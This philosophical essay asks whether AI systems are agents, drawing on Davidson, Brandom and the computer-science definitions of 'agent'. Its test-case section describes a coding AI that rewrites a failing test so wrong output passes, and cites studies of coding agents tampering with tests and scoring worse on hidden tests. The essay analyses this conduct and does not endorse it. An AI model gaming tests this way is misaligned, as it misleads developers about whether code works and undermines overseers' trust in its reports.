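# What Makes an Artificial System an Agent, and Must Agents Make Sense by Human Norms?

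## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine is an agent

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely to undergo or cause events. Adult humans have it if anything does, while a falling rock lacks it even when it causes damage. Philosophers disagree about most cases in between, including infants, insects, bacteria, companies and computer programs. Software firms now sell "AI agents" that write and test code with little supervision, and the name makes it easy to assume that these programs have already been shown to be agents.

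Asking whether a machine is an agent raises two questions. The first is what a system needs in order to act at all. The second is whether anything that acts must also make sense by the standards humans apply to one another, or whether there could be agents that no human could ever understand.

### Behaviour and action

A person's leg may move in much the same way when a doctor's hammer makes it jerk as when the person kicks a ball, but only the kick is something the person does. The same contrast applies to mental life. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong (2025) gives the example of working out the answer to a problem, as opposed to having it pop up while one's mind wanders.

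The philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers that go back to 1963, illustrates the difference with spilt coffee. If a man spills his coffee on purpose, that is plainly an action. If he tips out his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, he has not intentionally spilt coffee, but spilling it is still his doing because he intentionally emptied the cup. If somebody jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, he has done nothing. Davidson concludes more generally that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description.

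The phrase "under some description" matters because one action can have many descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. It was not intentional under the last, because the man did not know the prowler was there.

All this assumes that the man can act. Wong separates the "problem of action" (was this behaviour an exercise of the system's agency?) from the "problem of agenthood" (can the system act at all?). Philosophers of action have mostly worked on the first problem, since their examples were healthy adults and nobody doubted that they were agents. With a machine, we have to address the problem of agenthood first.

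### The standard theory of action

The usual explanation of what makes behaviour intentional appeals to propositional attitudes, which are mental states with a content that a sentence can express, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" explains acting for a reason by a pair of these attitudes, which it calls the primary reason. A primary reason for an action under a given description must combine a "pro attitude" (such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim) towards actions with a certain property and the agent's belief that the action, under that description, has that property. For example, a cook who adds sage to the stew wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will improve it. It follows from these two premises that there is something to be said for adding sage.

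The reason need not be a good one. Davidson imagines a man who has always had an urge to drink a can of paint but has never thought it worth doing. If he drinks it, the urge still explains why he did.

Davidson claims that the reason not only makes the action look sensible from the agent's side but also *causes* it. A driver approaching a turn may have a reason to signal, and may raise his arm, yet not raise it for that reason. Something has to distinguish the reason he merely had from the reason he acted on, and Davidson thinks only causation can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls the resulting view the standard theory. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if mental states that give the agent a reason for it cause it in the right way.

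It is hard to say what causing a movement "in the right way" requires. Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right kind of causing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks such deviant causal chains as the most serious and persistent problem for the causal theory of action. Similarly, finding a state inside a program that resembles a desire, and showing that it produced the output, would not yet show that the program acted.

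In 1963 Davidson thought he could explain intention through beliefs and desires. He later gave up this view because a person can intend to build a squirrel house without ever starting work on it or even deliberating about it. Most philosophers of action now treat intentions as distinct states that guide planning over time.

On the standard theory, asking whether a machine is an agent largely means asking whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and whether they cause what it does.

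### Moral agency, consciousness, intelligence

Moral agency, the capacity to bear moral responsibility for what one does, is on most views more demanding than agency. A toddler who throws a cup across the room has acted, but people don't hold her morally responsible. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the philosopher Jeff Sebo drew a similar distinction at a May 2026 symposium organised by the Canadian research consortium IVADO. Sebo distinguished minimal agency, which is goal-directed, adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise them in the light of reasons. He tied questions of responsibility and moral status more closely to the intentional and rational forms.

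The definition of agency leaves open whether an agent must have conscious experiences, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that this is still debated.

A system can also be intelligent without being an agent, or be an agent with little intelligence, at least in marginal cases. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton give an example of each in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). People do not usually count AlphaFold as an agent, because all it does is predict the structures of proteins. A sponge larva has only the forerunner of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and picks a spot on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton do think that intelligence and agency grow together, because acting on the world and seeing what happens is one of the main ways to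 learn about it. But this claim about how intelligence develops does not make the two words mean the same.

### What computer scientists mean by "agent"

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook on AI, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A function that pairs each possible history of inputs with an action completely describes the agent's behaviour. The definition does not require beliefs or desires. Russell and Norvig point out that even a pocket calculator fits, since one could regard it as choosing to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =". They add that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents.

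Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a sharper distinction. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they noted that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. This definition excludes a payroll program, which runs once and whose output does not normally change its later input. It includes thermostats and bacteria, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as extreme cases.

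Recent definitions are stricter. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as a tuple (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*) of goals, a policy generator that chooses actions as circumstances change, memory, and an environment. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses a definition from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel based on complex, consequential, goal-directed action across several domains with little external control. Both definitions exclude the calculator, but a "goal" in this sense can be a line of text that a user typed, and a system can have one without wanting anything. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) accordingly reminds software engineers that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and ethics".

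Wong complains that AI researchers assume without argument that their systems are agents. That seems a little unfair to Russell and Norvig, whose 1995 edition already included a disclaimer, which Franklin and Graesser quoted. The problem arises when someone treats the engineering definition as an answer to the philosophical question.

Part of the dispute may be about words. The call for papers for *Inquiry*'s *AI Agents* special issue, which Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne are editing, asks whether there is a truth of the matter about AI agency or whether we are deciding how to extend a term. Even if we are deciding, we need grounds for the decision, and the candidates are the conditions philosophers have been arguing over.

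### Four senses of "human norms"

The claim that agents must make sense "by human norms" could mean at least four things.

- **Standards of reason.** These include keeping one's beliefs consistent, drawing the conclusions they support and taking means to one's ends. Humans use them, but they may be no more peculiar to humans than arithmetic is. Davidson's account relies on them when it requires an action to be reasonable in the light of the agent's beliefs and desires, true or false, decent or nasty.
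- **The rules of a community's practices.** Telling a lie, repaying a debt and playing a knight's gambit are possible only in a setting of shared rules and conventions. A creature might reason faultlessly and take part in no such practice.
- **Likeness to human psychology.** Here the agent would need motives and emotions something like ours. The paint-drinker does well by the standards of reason (he wants to drink paint, he believes that this is paint, he drinks it) and badly by this one.
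- **Purposes set by humans.** On this reading the system makes sense if it does what its designers or users wanted from it.

An example from Russell and Norvig distinguishes the last sense from the others. If a robot vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. This is a faultless means to the end it was given, but useless to anyone who wanted a clean floor. So a machine's failure to do what its makers wanted does not show that it is irrational, much less that it is not an agent.

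### Two readings of "must be interpretable"

The word "must" is a second source of ambiguity. On the *constitutive* reading, nothing would be an agent unless someone could interpret it by human norms. Being interpretable would be part of what an agent is, just as being accepted is part of what money is. On the *evidential* reading, we could not tell that something was an agent unless we could interpret it that way, but it might still be one, just as a fossil that nobody could ever dig up is still a fossil.

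If no human could ever fit a system's behaviour into a pattern of beliefs and desires, the constitutive reading implies that the system is not an agent, whereas on the evidential reading alone it may be one, though we have no way to find out. People easily move from one reading to the other. An argument that interpreters cannot help relying on their own standards of reason supports at most the evidential reading. To support the constitutive reading, it needs the further premise that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than what a well-placed interpreter could find. Davidson's theory of interpretation is the best-known attempt to supply that premise.

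Wong draws a related contrast between behavioural approaches to agency, which look at what a system does, and architectural approaches, which look at how it works inside. He argues that if we found no plausible architecture behind a system's impressive behaviour, we would withdraw the claim that it is an agent. This suggests that behaviour is only evidence of agency. The argument does not refute the constitutive reading, though, because defenders of that reading can count what we learn about the system's insides as more material for the interpreter.

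The four senses of "norms" and two readings of "must" yield eight distinct claims, some much more plausible than others. Plausibly, we recognize agents more easily when their psychology resembles ours. Hardly anyone would say that serving human purposes is part of what being an agent is, because a disobedient servant would then not be an agent.

### Four test cases

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on and off. It meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, but once we know what it is for, we seem to know all we need to about it. Anyone who says it believes the room is cold needs to explain what the belief adds.

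A bacterium has no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that even organisms this simple adjust how they interact with their surroundings to keep themselves in existence, and that they have this goal without representing it. A bacterium can fail by its own standard, which a thermostat perhaps cannot do.

People talk about a chess engine's plans and threats, which helps them predict its moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton note that its developers found it played better as they removed human input. Humans still chose the game and defined winning.

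The **test-editing agent** is an AI system that a developer has told to make a failing software test pass. A test is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. The system rewrites the test to accept the wrong answer instead of fixing the faulty program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes "test-oracle tampering", meaning changes to the tests or other standards that decide whether code is correct, in its catalogue of how real coding agents game their tasks.

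There are at least three competing descriptions of what happened. One is that the system wanted the test to pass and believed that editing it would make it pass. That desire and belief would together form a coherent primary reason in Davidson's sense. If this description is right, then locking the test file should lead the system to look for another way to make the test pass, such as writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs.

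Perhaps the system *misread the task*. It wanted to do what the developer asked, but thought that meant getting the test to pass by any means, or thought the test itself was at fault. If so, clearer instructions should fix the problem. One logged case in *The Verification Horizon* shows how hard this can be to judge. The system recalled an instruction that it did not "have to" modify any tests, then wrote a new test file in the project's test directory and ran it. The paper classes this as tampering. A charitable colleague might call it ordinary debugging, and the recalled wording neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids modifying tests.

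Or perhaps the system wanted nothing. Its training rewarded outputs that ended in passing tests, and such training leaves behind a habit of editing tests. On the standard theory, the editing would then be behaviour but not action. But the training history alone doesn't show that the system wanted nothing, because training might have produced a desire, much as evolution produced hunger.

Measuring a system's behaviour more carefully does not show whether it wanted the wrong thing, misunderstood the task or wanted nothing. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks and subtracts their pass rate on hidden tests from their pass rate on visible ones. The gap grows with the complexity of the task, which is good evidence that agents often miss what the developer wanted, but all three kinds of system could produce the same gap.

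### Four kinds of view

*Narrow accounts* limit agency to creatures that act for reasons through human-like beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson thought that only humans qualify, because he thought such attitudes require language. These accounts exclude the thermostat and the bacterium, and they count the two computer systems as agents only if the systems have the required attitudes. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models have any of them.

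*Broad accounts* treat any system as an agent if it regulates its interactions with its surroundings towards some goal or norm. They include the bacterium, but they don't always include more machines than narrower accounts do. Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to maintain itself through its metabolism, which excludes the chess engine and the test-editing agent. At the symposium, Barandiaran suggested that current AI may be intelligence without agency.

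*Graded accounts* replace the yes-or-no question with a profile of the system across several dimensions. Chai and Railton list seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. The chess engine might then score high on expected value and low on choosing its own goals, and there would be no further fact about whether it is "really" an agent.

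Such accounts usually assume that humans can work out in advance what any possible agent must be like. The philosopher David Roden calls this assumption bounded. On the *unbounded view*, which rejects it, a list of conditions drawn from humans, bacteria and present-day software may describe only the agents we happen to know of.

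## The view that an agent must be interpretable as rational

Davidson's theory of action explains acting in terms of beliefs and desires, but leaves open what it takes to have them. His answer is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. The interpreter's standards are the standards of reason, so if Davidson is right, nothing that can't be interpreted by those standards can act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his influence has waned since the 1970s and 1980s, and philosophers now discuss his work mainly in connection with particular questions, especially about mind and action.

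### Radical interpretation

Davidson, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, asks how an interpreter could work out what people mean and think if she doesn't know their language, has no dictionary or bilingual guide, and may not assume that they resemble her in culture or psychology. He calls this radical interpretation. Ellis points out in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson came to treat it as a thought experiment rather than a description of how people actually understand each other. He wanted it to show how meaning, belief and desire depend on one another.

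The interpreter can observe what a speaker does and says. Davidson also lets her detect when the speaker holds a sentence true, which she can do without knowing what the sentence means. But whether he holds it true depends on both what he means by it and what he believes, and she starts out knowing neither. Suppose he accepts "Gavagai" (Quine's example) whenever a rabbit runs past. He may mean that there is a rabbit, but he would also accept the sentence if it meant "there is a hare" and he couldn't tell hares from rabbits.

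Desire adds another unknown. Which of two bets a person takes depends on how likely she thinks the outcomes are and on how much she wants them. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to separate these. Let *p* be the probability she gives to some event that doesn't matter to her in itself, and let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be the values she puts on two prizes, of which she prefers A. One bet pays A if the event happens and B if it doesn't. The other bet swaps the prizes. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, then

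*p*·*u*(A) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(B) = *p*·*u*(B) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(A),

which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) = 0. She prefers A, so the second factor isn't zero, and *p* must be ½. We have found a probability without first knowing how much she values the prizes, and we can now use bets on this event to measure her other values. But the method only works if she chooses consistently, by expected value. If her choices followed no pattern, the equation would tell us nothing about her. So the assumption that she is rational comes in before the first measurement.

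Davidson took from Ramsey the idea of holding one unknown fixed while solving for another. With speech, the interpreter holds belief fixed:

1. She records which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances.
2. She assumes that he is mostly right, by her own lights, about what is in front of him. If he accepts "Gavagai" when rabbits run past, he probably believes that a rabbit is running past.
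3. She writes down a hypothesis: "Gavagai" is true, when he says it, if and only if there is a rabbit nearby.
4. She looks for words that recur across sentences and gives each a rule, so that a limited stock of rules yields a truth condition for every sentence he could utter.
5. Where her theory makes him look foolish, she revises it. Sometimes she changes what a word means, and sometimes she credits him with an understandable mistake.

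*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) gives an everyday example of the last step. A ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

### The principle of charity

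The rule that an interpreter must take the creature she is interpreting to be largely rational and largely right is the principle of charity. Davidson insists that it is "not an option". Until the interpreter has matched a good many of the speaker's sentences with her own, she hasn't found any beliefs of his that could be false. (Some philosophers would have her assume instead that he thinks as she would in his place, a rival principle of "humanity".)

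Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, separates two requirements that Davidson did not distinguish in his early work. The first, coherence, is that the speaker's attitudes must fit together and give him reasons for what he does. The second, correspondence, is that his beliefs about his surroundings must be mostly true. Ludwig finds coherence much easier to defend, because it comes from what we mean by an agent. The more incoherent we imagine someone's supposed beliefs and aims to be, the less clear it is that there is an agent at all.

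The usual defence of correspondence, the principle that speakers are mostly right, is that a radical interpreter could never get started without it. This defence works only if we already know that a radical interpreter could succeed with any speaker. Ludwig compares it to defending the uniformity of nature on the ground that our predictions depend on it. In practice, we can interpret other people without the principle because we know that they have bodies and minds much like ours, but we can't rely on that similarity when we interpret a machine.

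Charity leaves room for a lot of irrationality. In a well-known experiment, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, C, 5 and 4. People have to turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right choice is E and 4, but many people turn over E and 5. Some psychologists concluded from results like this that humans aren't rational animals. Ludwig replies that we can call the choice a mistake only because we already take these people to be rational in other ways, such as understanding the instructions, wanting to follow them and knowing what a vowel is.

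### Why one belief requires many

The coherence requirement rests on holism, the claim that beliefs and desires come only in networks. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, illustrate holism with the intention to pour a cup of coffee. Suppose we say that a woman tipping a pot over a cup wants to pour coffee and believes that tipping the pot will do it. For that description to be true, she must also believe that there is coffee in the pot, that coffee is a liquid, that liquids run out of spouts, and that the cup is under the spout and will hold the coffee. If she didn't believe that coffee is a liquid, tipping the pot would no longer make sense as a way of getting coffee into the cup, and we would lose our reason for saying that she poured it intentionally.

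Her desire also depends on her having other desires. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, which reprints two 1990 papers on thinking machines, observes that ordinary desires compete with one another, change with experience and fade after repeated frustration. The woman wants coffee in the cup but not on the tablecloth, so she stops pouring when the cup is full.

Someone with a belief about coffee doesn't need any exact list of further beliefs, and she can have strange ideas about where coffee comes from. But if we took away enough of the network of beliefs around it, nothing would make her belief a belief about coffee. The same consideration shows why we don't need to say that a vending machine wants to pour coffee, since a timer and a valve explain everything it does.

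### Could there be a language nobody could translate?

If we can interpret others only by finding that they largely agree with us, we could never discover a language or a mind completely unlike our own. In his 1974 paper, Davidson goes further and argues that we can't make sense of the idea of such a language or mind.

Davidson first considers a quick argument. Any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech, so there can be no untranslatable language. He thinks the conclusion is true but the argument unsatisfactory, because it amounts to little more than stipulating that a language must be translatable.

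In his longer argument, Davidson asks what else could make something a language. Believers in alien conceptual schemes usually answer that a language organizes the world or our experience, or else that it fits them. Davidson replies that we can organize only what has parts. Someone can tidy a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would be baffled by an order to arrange the closet itself and leave the clothes alone. If the parts are events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, a language that organizes them must be very like ours. He adds that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

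Davidson then turns to a test that the logician Alfred Tarski devised for theories of truth. An acceptable theory of truth for German, stated in English, must entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other German sentence. The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation, so we don't understand "true but untranslatable" either.

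This is stronger than the evidential reading, because it concerns what we can intelligibly suppose as well as what we could find out. It is still weaker than the constitutive reading, because Tarski's test applies to theories that we state in our language and leaves open whether the aliens could state one in theirs. Davidson words his own conclusion as a claim about us, saying that we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. He also refuses to conclude that all speakers share a single scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same.

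As a proposed counterexample, the philosopher Timothy Williamson imagined Martians who are as far above us in intelligence as we are above cats, and whose language we mostly cannot understand. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006) defends Davidson by separating intelligence from rationality. Many English speakers will never understand what mathematicians mean by "Hausdorff space", yet the phrase is part of English. Martian may likewise be learnable in principle but too hard for us in practice. If it isn't learnable even in principle, Mantykoski calls it a "superlanguage" and says that truth in our sense does not apply to it.

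The comparison with mathematics works well against Martians who are merely clever. The talk of superlanguage looks too much like the decree Davidson wanted to avoid. It withholds the word "language" from whatever the Martians are doing and doesn't settle whether they are acting. (Hyperplastic agents, imagined systems that could rewrite their own workings at will, raise a similar difficulty.)

### The missing premise

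Ellis states precisely the premise that Davidson still needs, which is that for every thinker, some possible interpreter could discover its beliefs, given access to everything the thinker would do in any circumstances. Ellis suggests that arguing without this premise would be like concluding that all chairs feel good to sit in because comfortable ones do.

Ellis questions the premise by imagining a man who wants above all to hide his thoughts from anyone who tries to identify them, and who would rather die than reveal them. Ellis sees little reason to think either that such a man is impossible or that any interpreter could work out what he thinks. The example isn't decisive, though, because what the man would do in any circumstances includes what he would do if he were sure that nobody was watching.

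The best case for the premise is Ludwig's argument that we have the concepts of belief and desire because they let us make systematic sense of what something does. On this view, where they make no sense of its behaviour, supposing that it has beliefs and desires serves no purpose. This is a strong argument against someone who says that a boulder might have hidden beliefs, but a weaker one against Williamson's Martians, whose behaviour might make excellent sense to other Martians.

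Being interpretable is not the same as making sense by human norms. Ellis's premise requires only *some* possible interpreter, who might be a Martian. To conclude that every agent must make sense to humans, Davidson needs the further claim that humans can interpret whatever any other mind can. In 1990 Davidson writes that "what we could not interpret is not thought". This states the constitutive reading outright, apparently with humans as the interpreters, but the argument about translation doesn't prove it.

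### From belief to language

Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language can think. If he is right, this might close part of the gap, because speakers, at least, must be interpretable by somebody.

One of Davidson's arguments starts from a dog barking up an oak after a cat. Nothing the dog could do would settle whether it thinks that a cat went up the tree or that a furry quadruped with whiskers went up the oak, and either belief would require many others that we have no idea how to check. Davidson admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive. Ludwig suggests that we can describe the dog's belief with a class of sentences that serve equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperature. On this view, the dog does have a belief, though a coarser one than ours.

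Davidson's main argument is more ambitious:

1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
2. To have that concept, it must grasp the difference between how it takes things to be and how they are. In other words, it needs the concept of error.
3. It can have the concept of error only if it communicates with others.
4. So only creatures with language have beliefs, and only they have the other propositional attitudes, since these depend on belief.

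He supports the first step by appealing to surprise. A man who reaches for a coin and finds his pocket empty stops believing that he has a coin, but he also realizes that his belief was wrong. To realize this, he needs the idea of a belief.

Davidson relies on triangulation for the third step, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. If one calls out "rabbit" and the other can see no rabbit, they have a use for the idea of a mistake. Triangulation is also supposed to settle what a thought is about. A belief about a rabbit has countless causes, going back to the Big Bang, but it is about the rabbit because the two creatures' responses converge on that cause.

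Both steps are doubtful. Ludwig cites research suggesting that young children who can already talk go through a stage when they can't recognize that they once held a false belief. If so, they have beliefs without the kind of surprise that Davidson requires. Ludwig also notes that a creature could use the concept of error outside conversation, to correct its own past beliefs. Davidson himself wrote "I confess I do not know how to show this" about the link between the idea of objective truth and communication, but added that he knew of no way to arrive at that idea except through communication.

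Davidson's argument may also be circular. Ellis argues that Davidson's claims about how beliefs get their content come from what a radical interpreter has to assume. They apply to all believers only if all believers are interpretable, which the link between thought and language was supposed to help establish.

Couto (2022) thinks that Davidson was sceptical about animal thought and that critics have misread him as denying it. When Davidson discussed monkeys that give alarm calls, he said he was not arguing that they lack intentions or beliefs. On Couto's reading, he held only that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks. This interpretation fits Davidson's more cautious remarks and makes his argument easier to accept, but it also turns the argument into a defence of the evidential reading. It is hard to reconcile with Davidson's flat statement in 1990 that what we could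 not interpret is not thought.

### What Davidson said about machines

In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson simplifies the set-up so that the interrogator faces a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. If the object gives sensible answers in perfect English, somebody's thought must lie behind them, but it might be the programmer's. The programmer could have connected the words to things in the world and given the machine only rules for connecting words to other words. The machine would then mean nothing by the sentences on the screen, even though they would have a meaning.

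So Davidson lets the interrogator see the object and watch it respond to things they can both observe. Even this isn't enough, because thought requires a history. Someone who says "dog" in front of dogs, but learned the word from lookalike animals of another kind, doesn't mean by it what we mean. In "Representation and Interpretation", also from 1990, Davidson imagines lightning striking a rotten log and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy would greet his friends in what sounded like English, but he denies that it would have thoughts, because it has never interacted with the things it seems to talk about.

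Davidson had no objection to machines as such. If a friend turned out to be silicon inside, he would change his mind about what people can be built from and go on regarding the friend as a person. He held that an artefact could think, but only if a human interpreter could understand it, which he believed would require an appropriate history and a physical resemblance to a person "in important ways". The computers he knew also lacked the necessary network of beliefs and concepts. A flight database can display when the plane leaves Turin for London without knowing what a flight is, and a chess program can't want to win unless it understands what winning is in general.

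In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski rejects Davidson's demand for causal contact. He grants that some concepts depend on a causal link with their objects but denies that being rational requires one. Arithmetic is a difficult case for Davidson's requirement, since nobody has causal contact with numbers. The requirement is more plausible for thoughts about physical things such as dogs and coffee.

### Infants, animals and the sharp divide

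The most familiar objection is that infants and animals plainly do things. Strasser and Wilby cite studies suggesting that both have the social abilities to take part in joint actions. Ludwig recalls an ancient story about a hunting dog that comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs two of them, finds no scent and sets off down the third without sniffing.

A defender of Davidson can say that talk of belief is only a convenience here, as it is with a heat-seeking missile. Couto considers vervet monkeys, whose young often give the wrong alarm call and whose elders seem to correct them. Against such cases, Davidson argues that correction can improve a creature's dispositions without giving it the idea of being incorrect. He compares toilet training a child to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow.

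This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the monkeys have no beliefs. We have a complete explanation of the missile's behavior that doesn't mention belief, but we usually don't have one for monkeys and infants. Language doesn't remove all doubt either, because, as Couto acknowledges, Davidson's own view allows more than one interpretation to fit everything a speaker says and does.

Strasser and Wilby also object to the sharp divide Davidson draws between having some propositional attitudes and having none, a difference he called "dramatic". If the attitudes arrive only as a whole network, there seems to be no gradual way to acquire them, so they must appear suddenly at some point both in evolution and in every child's development.

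Holism doesn't quite commit Davidson to that. It rules out a creature with exactly one belief, but a network of beliefs can start out sparse and fill in over time. Davidson calls thoughtfulness "a matter of degree" in "Turing's Test" and gives the developing child as his example. This is a good reply, but if a two-year-old has a sparse network, it is hard to insist that a chimpanzee has none, and the narrow account starts to turn into a graded one.

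A friendlier objection is that an interpreter needs to attribute more than beliefs and desires. Someone who reports a measurement also takes on practical commitments to check it again if it clashes with another reading and to withdraw it if it was wrong. A person can want to be right and believe that checking helps, yet still ignore every correction, so having these attitudes doesn't amount to holding oneself to those commitments. Davidson could accept this point, because an interpreter can look for such commitments in what people do. But he would have to add them to his list of what makes something an agent, which would move him towards Robert Brandom's view that thinking consists in being answerable to shared norms.

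### The test-editing agent

Davidson died in 2003 and never considered anything like the test-editing agent, so we have to apply his conditions ourselves. The system has, at least on the surface, the language that the dog lacked. It takes instructions in English and can answer questions about what it did. It also shares a small world with the developer. If it reports that a test is failing, the developer can run the test to check. The interrogator in Turing's set-up could not check the machine's answers in this way.

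Besides locking the test file, an interpreter could check whether the system distinguishes a test from the program being tested and whether it expects its edits to change the result. If it reliably passes such checks, she has grounds for crediting it with the desire and belief that would explain the edit. She would still face the problem of the ketch and the yawl. The edit would be reasonable if the system had a different aim from the developer's, or if it understood "make the test pass" differently, so she can't use charity to choose between these explanations from a single edit.

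The system's history is a bigger obstacle. If its training included running code and getting the results back, it has interacted with tests, but it may know about coffee only from other people's sentences. Yet holism makes it awkward to grant the system thoughts about tests while denying it thoughts about most other things, because the concept of a test depends on the concepts of a mistake, a purpose and a person who wants the program to work. The system also doesn't physically resemble a human being.

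Davidson, then, would probably have refused to call the system an agent under the conditions he set out in 1990. Physical resemblance seems the weakest of those conditions. It was meant to let an interpreter see what the object is responding to, and for a system that works on files, a record of what it opened, changed and ran does that fairly well. If we drop this condition, whether the system is an agent depends on how much of the supporting network it has, which we would have to learn by watching it across many tasks.

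## The view that an agent must answer to shared norms

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that believing and acting consist in taking up positions in a practice whose members hold one another to account. The relevant norms are the rules of a community's practices. Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, watches a speaker and works out what he believes, without having to argue with him or hold him to his word. Brandom thinks this leaves out what makes somebody a thinker and an agent.

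Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, accepts Davidson's test, by which a group is rational if we can map its noises and movements onto our own talk well enough to converse with its members. But this is only a criterion, just as turning litmus paper red is a criterion of being an acid. We still need to know what the group is doing that makes the mapping possible.

### Keeping score

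Brandom starts with assertion. Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, and she has to give reasons for the claim if somebody properly challenges her. If she can meet the challenge, she is *entitled* to it. People can be committed without being entitled, as when someone insists on a rumour he can't back up.

Participants in a conversation keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to. Brandom calls this deontic scorekeeping ("deontic" means concerning duties and permissions). The significance of a speech act is the difference it makes to the score. If σ is the score before someone asserts a sentence *p*, and σ′ is the score afterwards, then the content of *p* is roughly the function *f* that gives σ′ = *f*(σ) for every possible σ. To work out the new score, participants need to know which claims follow from *p*, which it supports without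 guaranteeing, and which are incompatible with it, since nobody can be entitled to two incompatible claims at once.

In an example adapted from Brandom, Omar has told Ruth that every yacht in the harbour is a sloop, a boat with one mast. Ruth remarks that a yacht called the *John B.* is there. Omar adds this to her commitments. He also counts her as committed to the claim that the *John B.* is a sloop, whether or not she realizes it, because he thinks it follows. He has no reason to doubt her remark, so he treats her as entitled to it and accepts it himself.

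Then Ruth mentions that she spent the weekend painting both of the boat's masts. On Omar's score, she is now committed to the boat having one mast and to its having two. On her own score, she is committed only to its having two, because she never accepted that all the yachts were sloops. She thinks Omar is the one who contradicts himself, if he believes her about the masts. He asks whether she is sure it was the *John B.*, and she says she saw the name on the stern. That is a good reason, so she keeps her entitlement to the claim, and Omar withdraws his claim about the yachts, along with anything he had inferred from it. If Ruth had had no answer, she would have lost her entitlement but remained committed to the two masts until she took the claim back.

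People can also enter this game by observing things and leave it by acting. Someone enters it by seeing a red buoy and saying that it is red. Someone else leaves it by saying that he will paint the mast and picking up a brush. Others can then ask him why and assess whether he has done what he undertook to do. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom credits Kant with the idea that judging and acting both apply concepts, and that concepts are rules that determine what a knower or an agent is responsible for. If this is right, being an agent is more like being a party to a contract than like having a certain mechanism in one's head.

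### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and sentences intentionality. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Roden explains in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* that Brandom says the same about maze-running robots and fly-catching frogs. We can make sense of what they do by attributing beliefs to them, but the content of those beliefs comes from us. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things also lacks intentionality of its own, because it doesn't grasp that whatever is red is coloured.

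Brandom argues that not all intentionality can be derived. If one creature's states are about something only because a second creature interprets them that way, the second creature's interpretation must itself be about something. If that interpretation depended on a third interpreter, and so on without end, no creature's states would be about anything. So some creatures must have original intentionality. Brandom finds it in communities whose members keep score on one another, since they give content to each other's claims without an outside interpreter.

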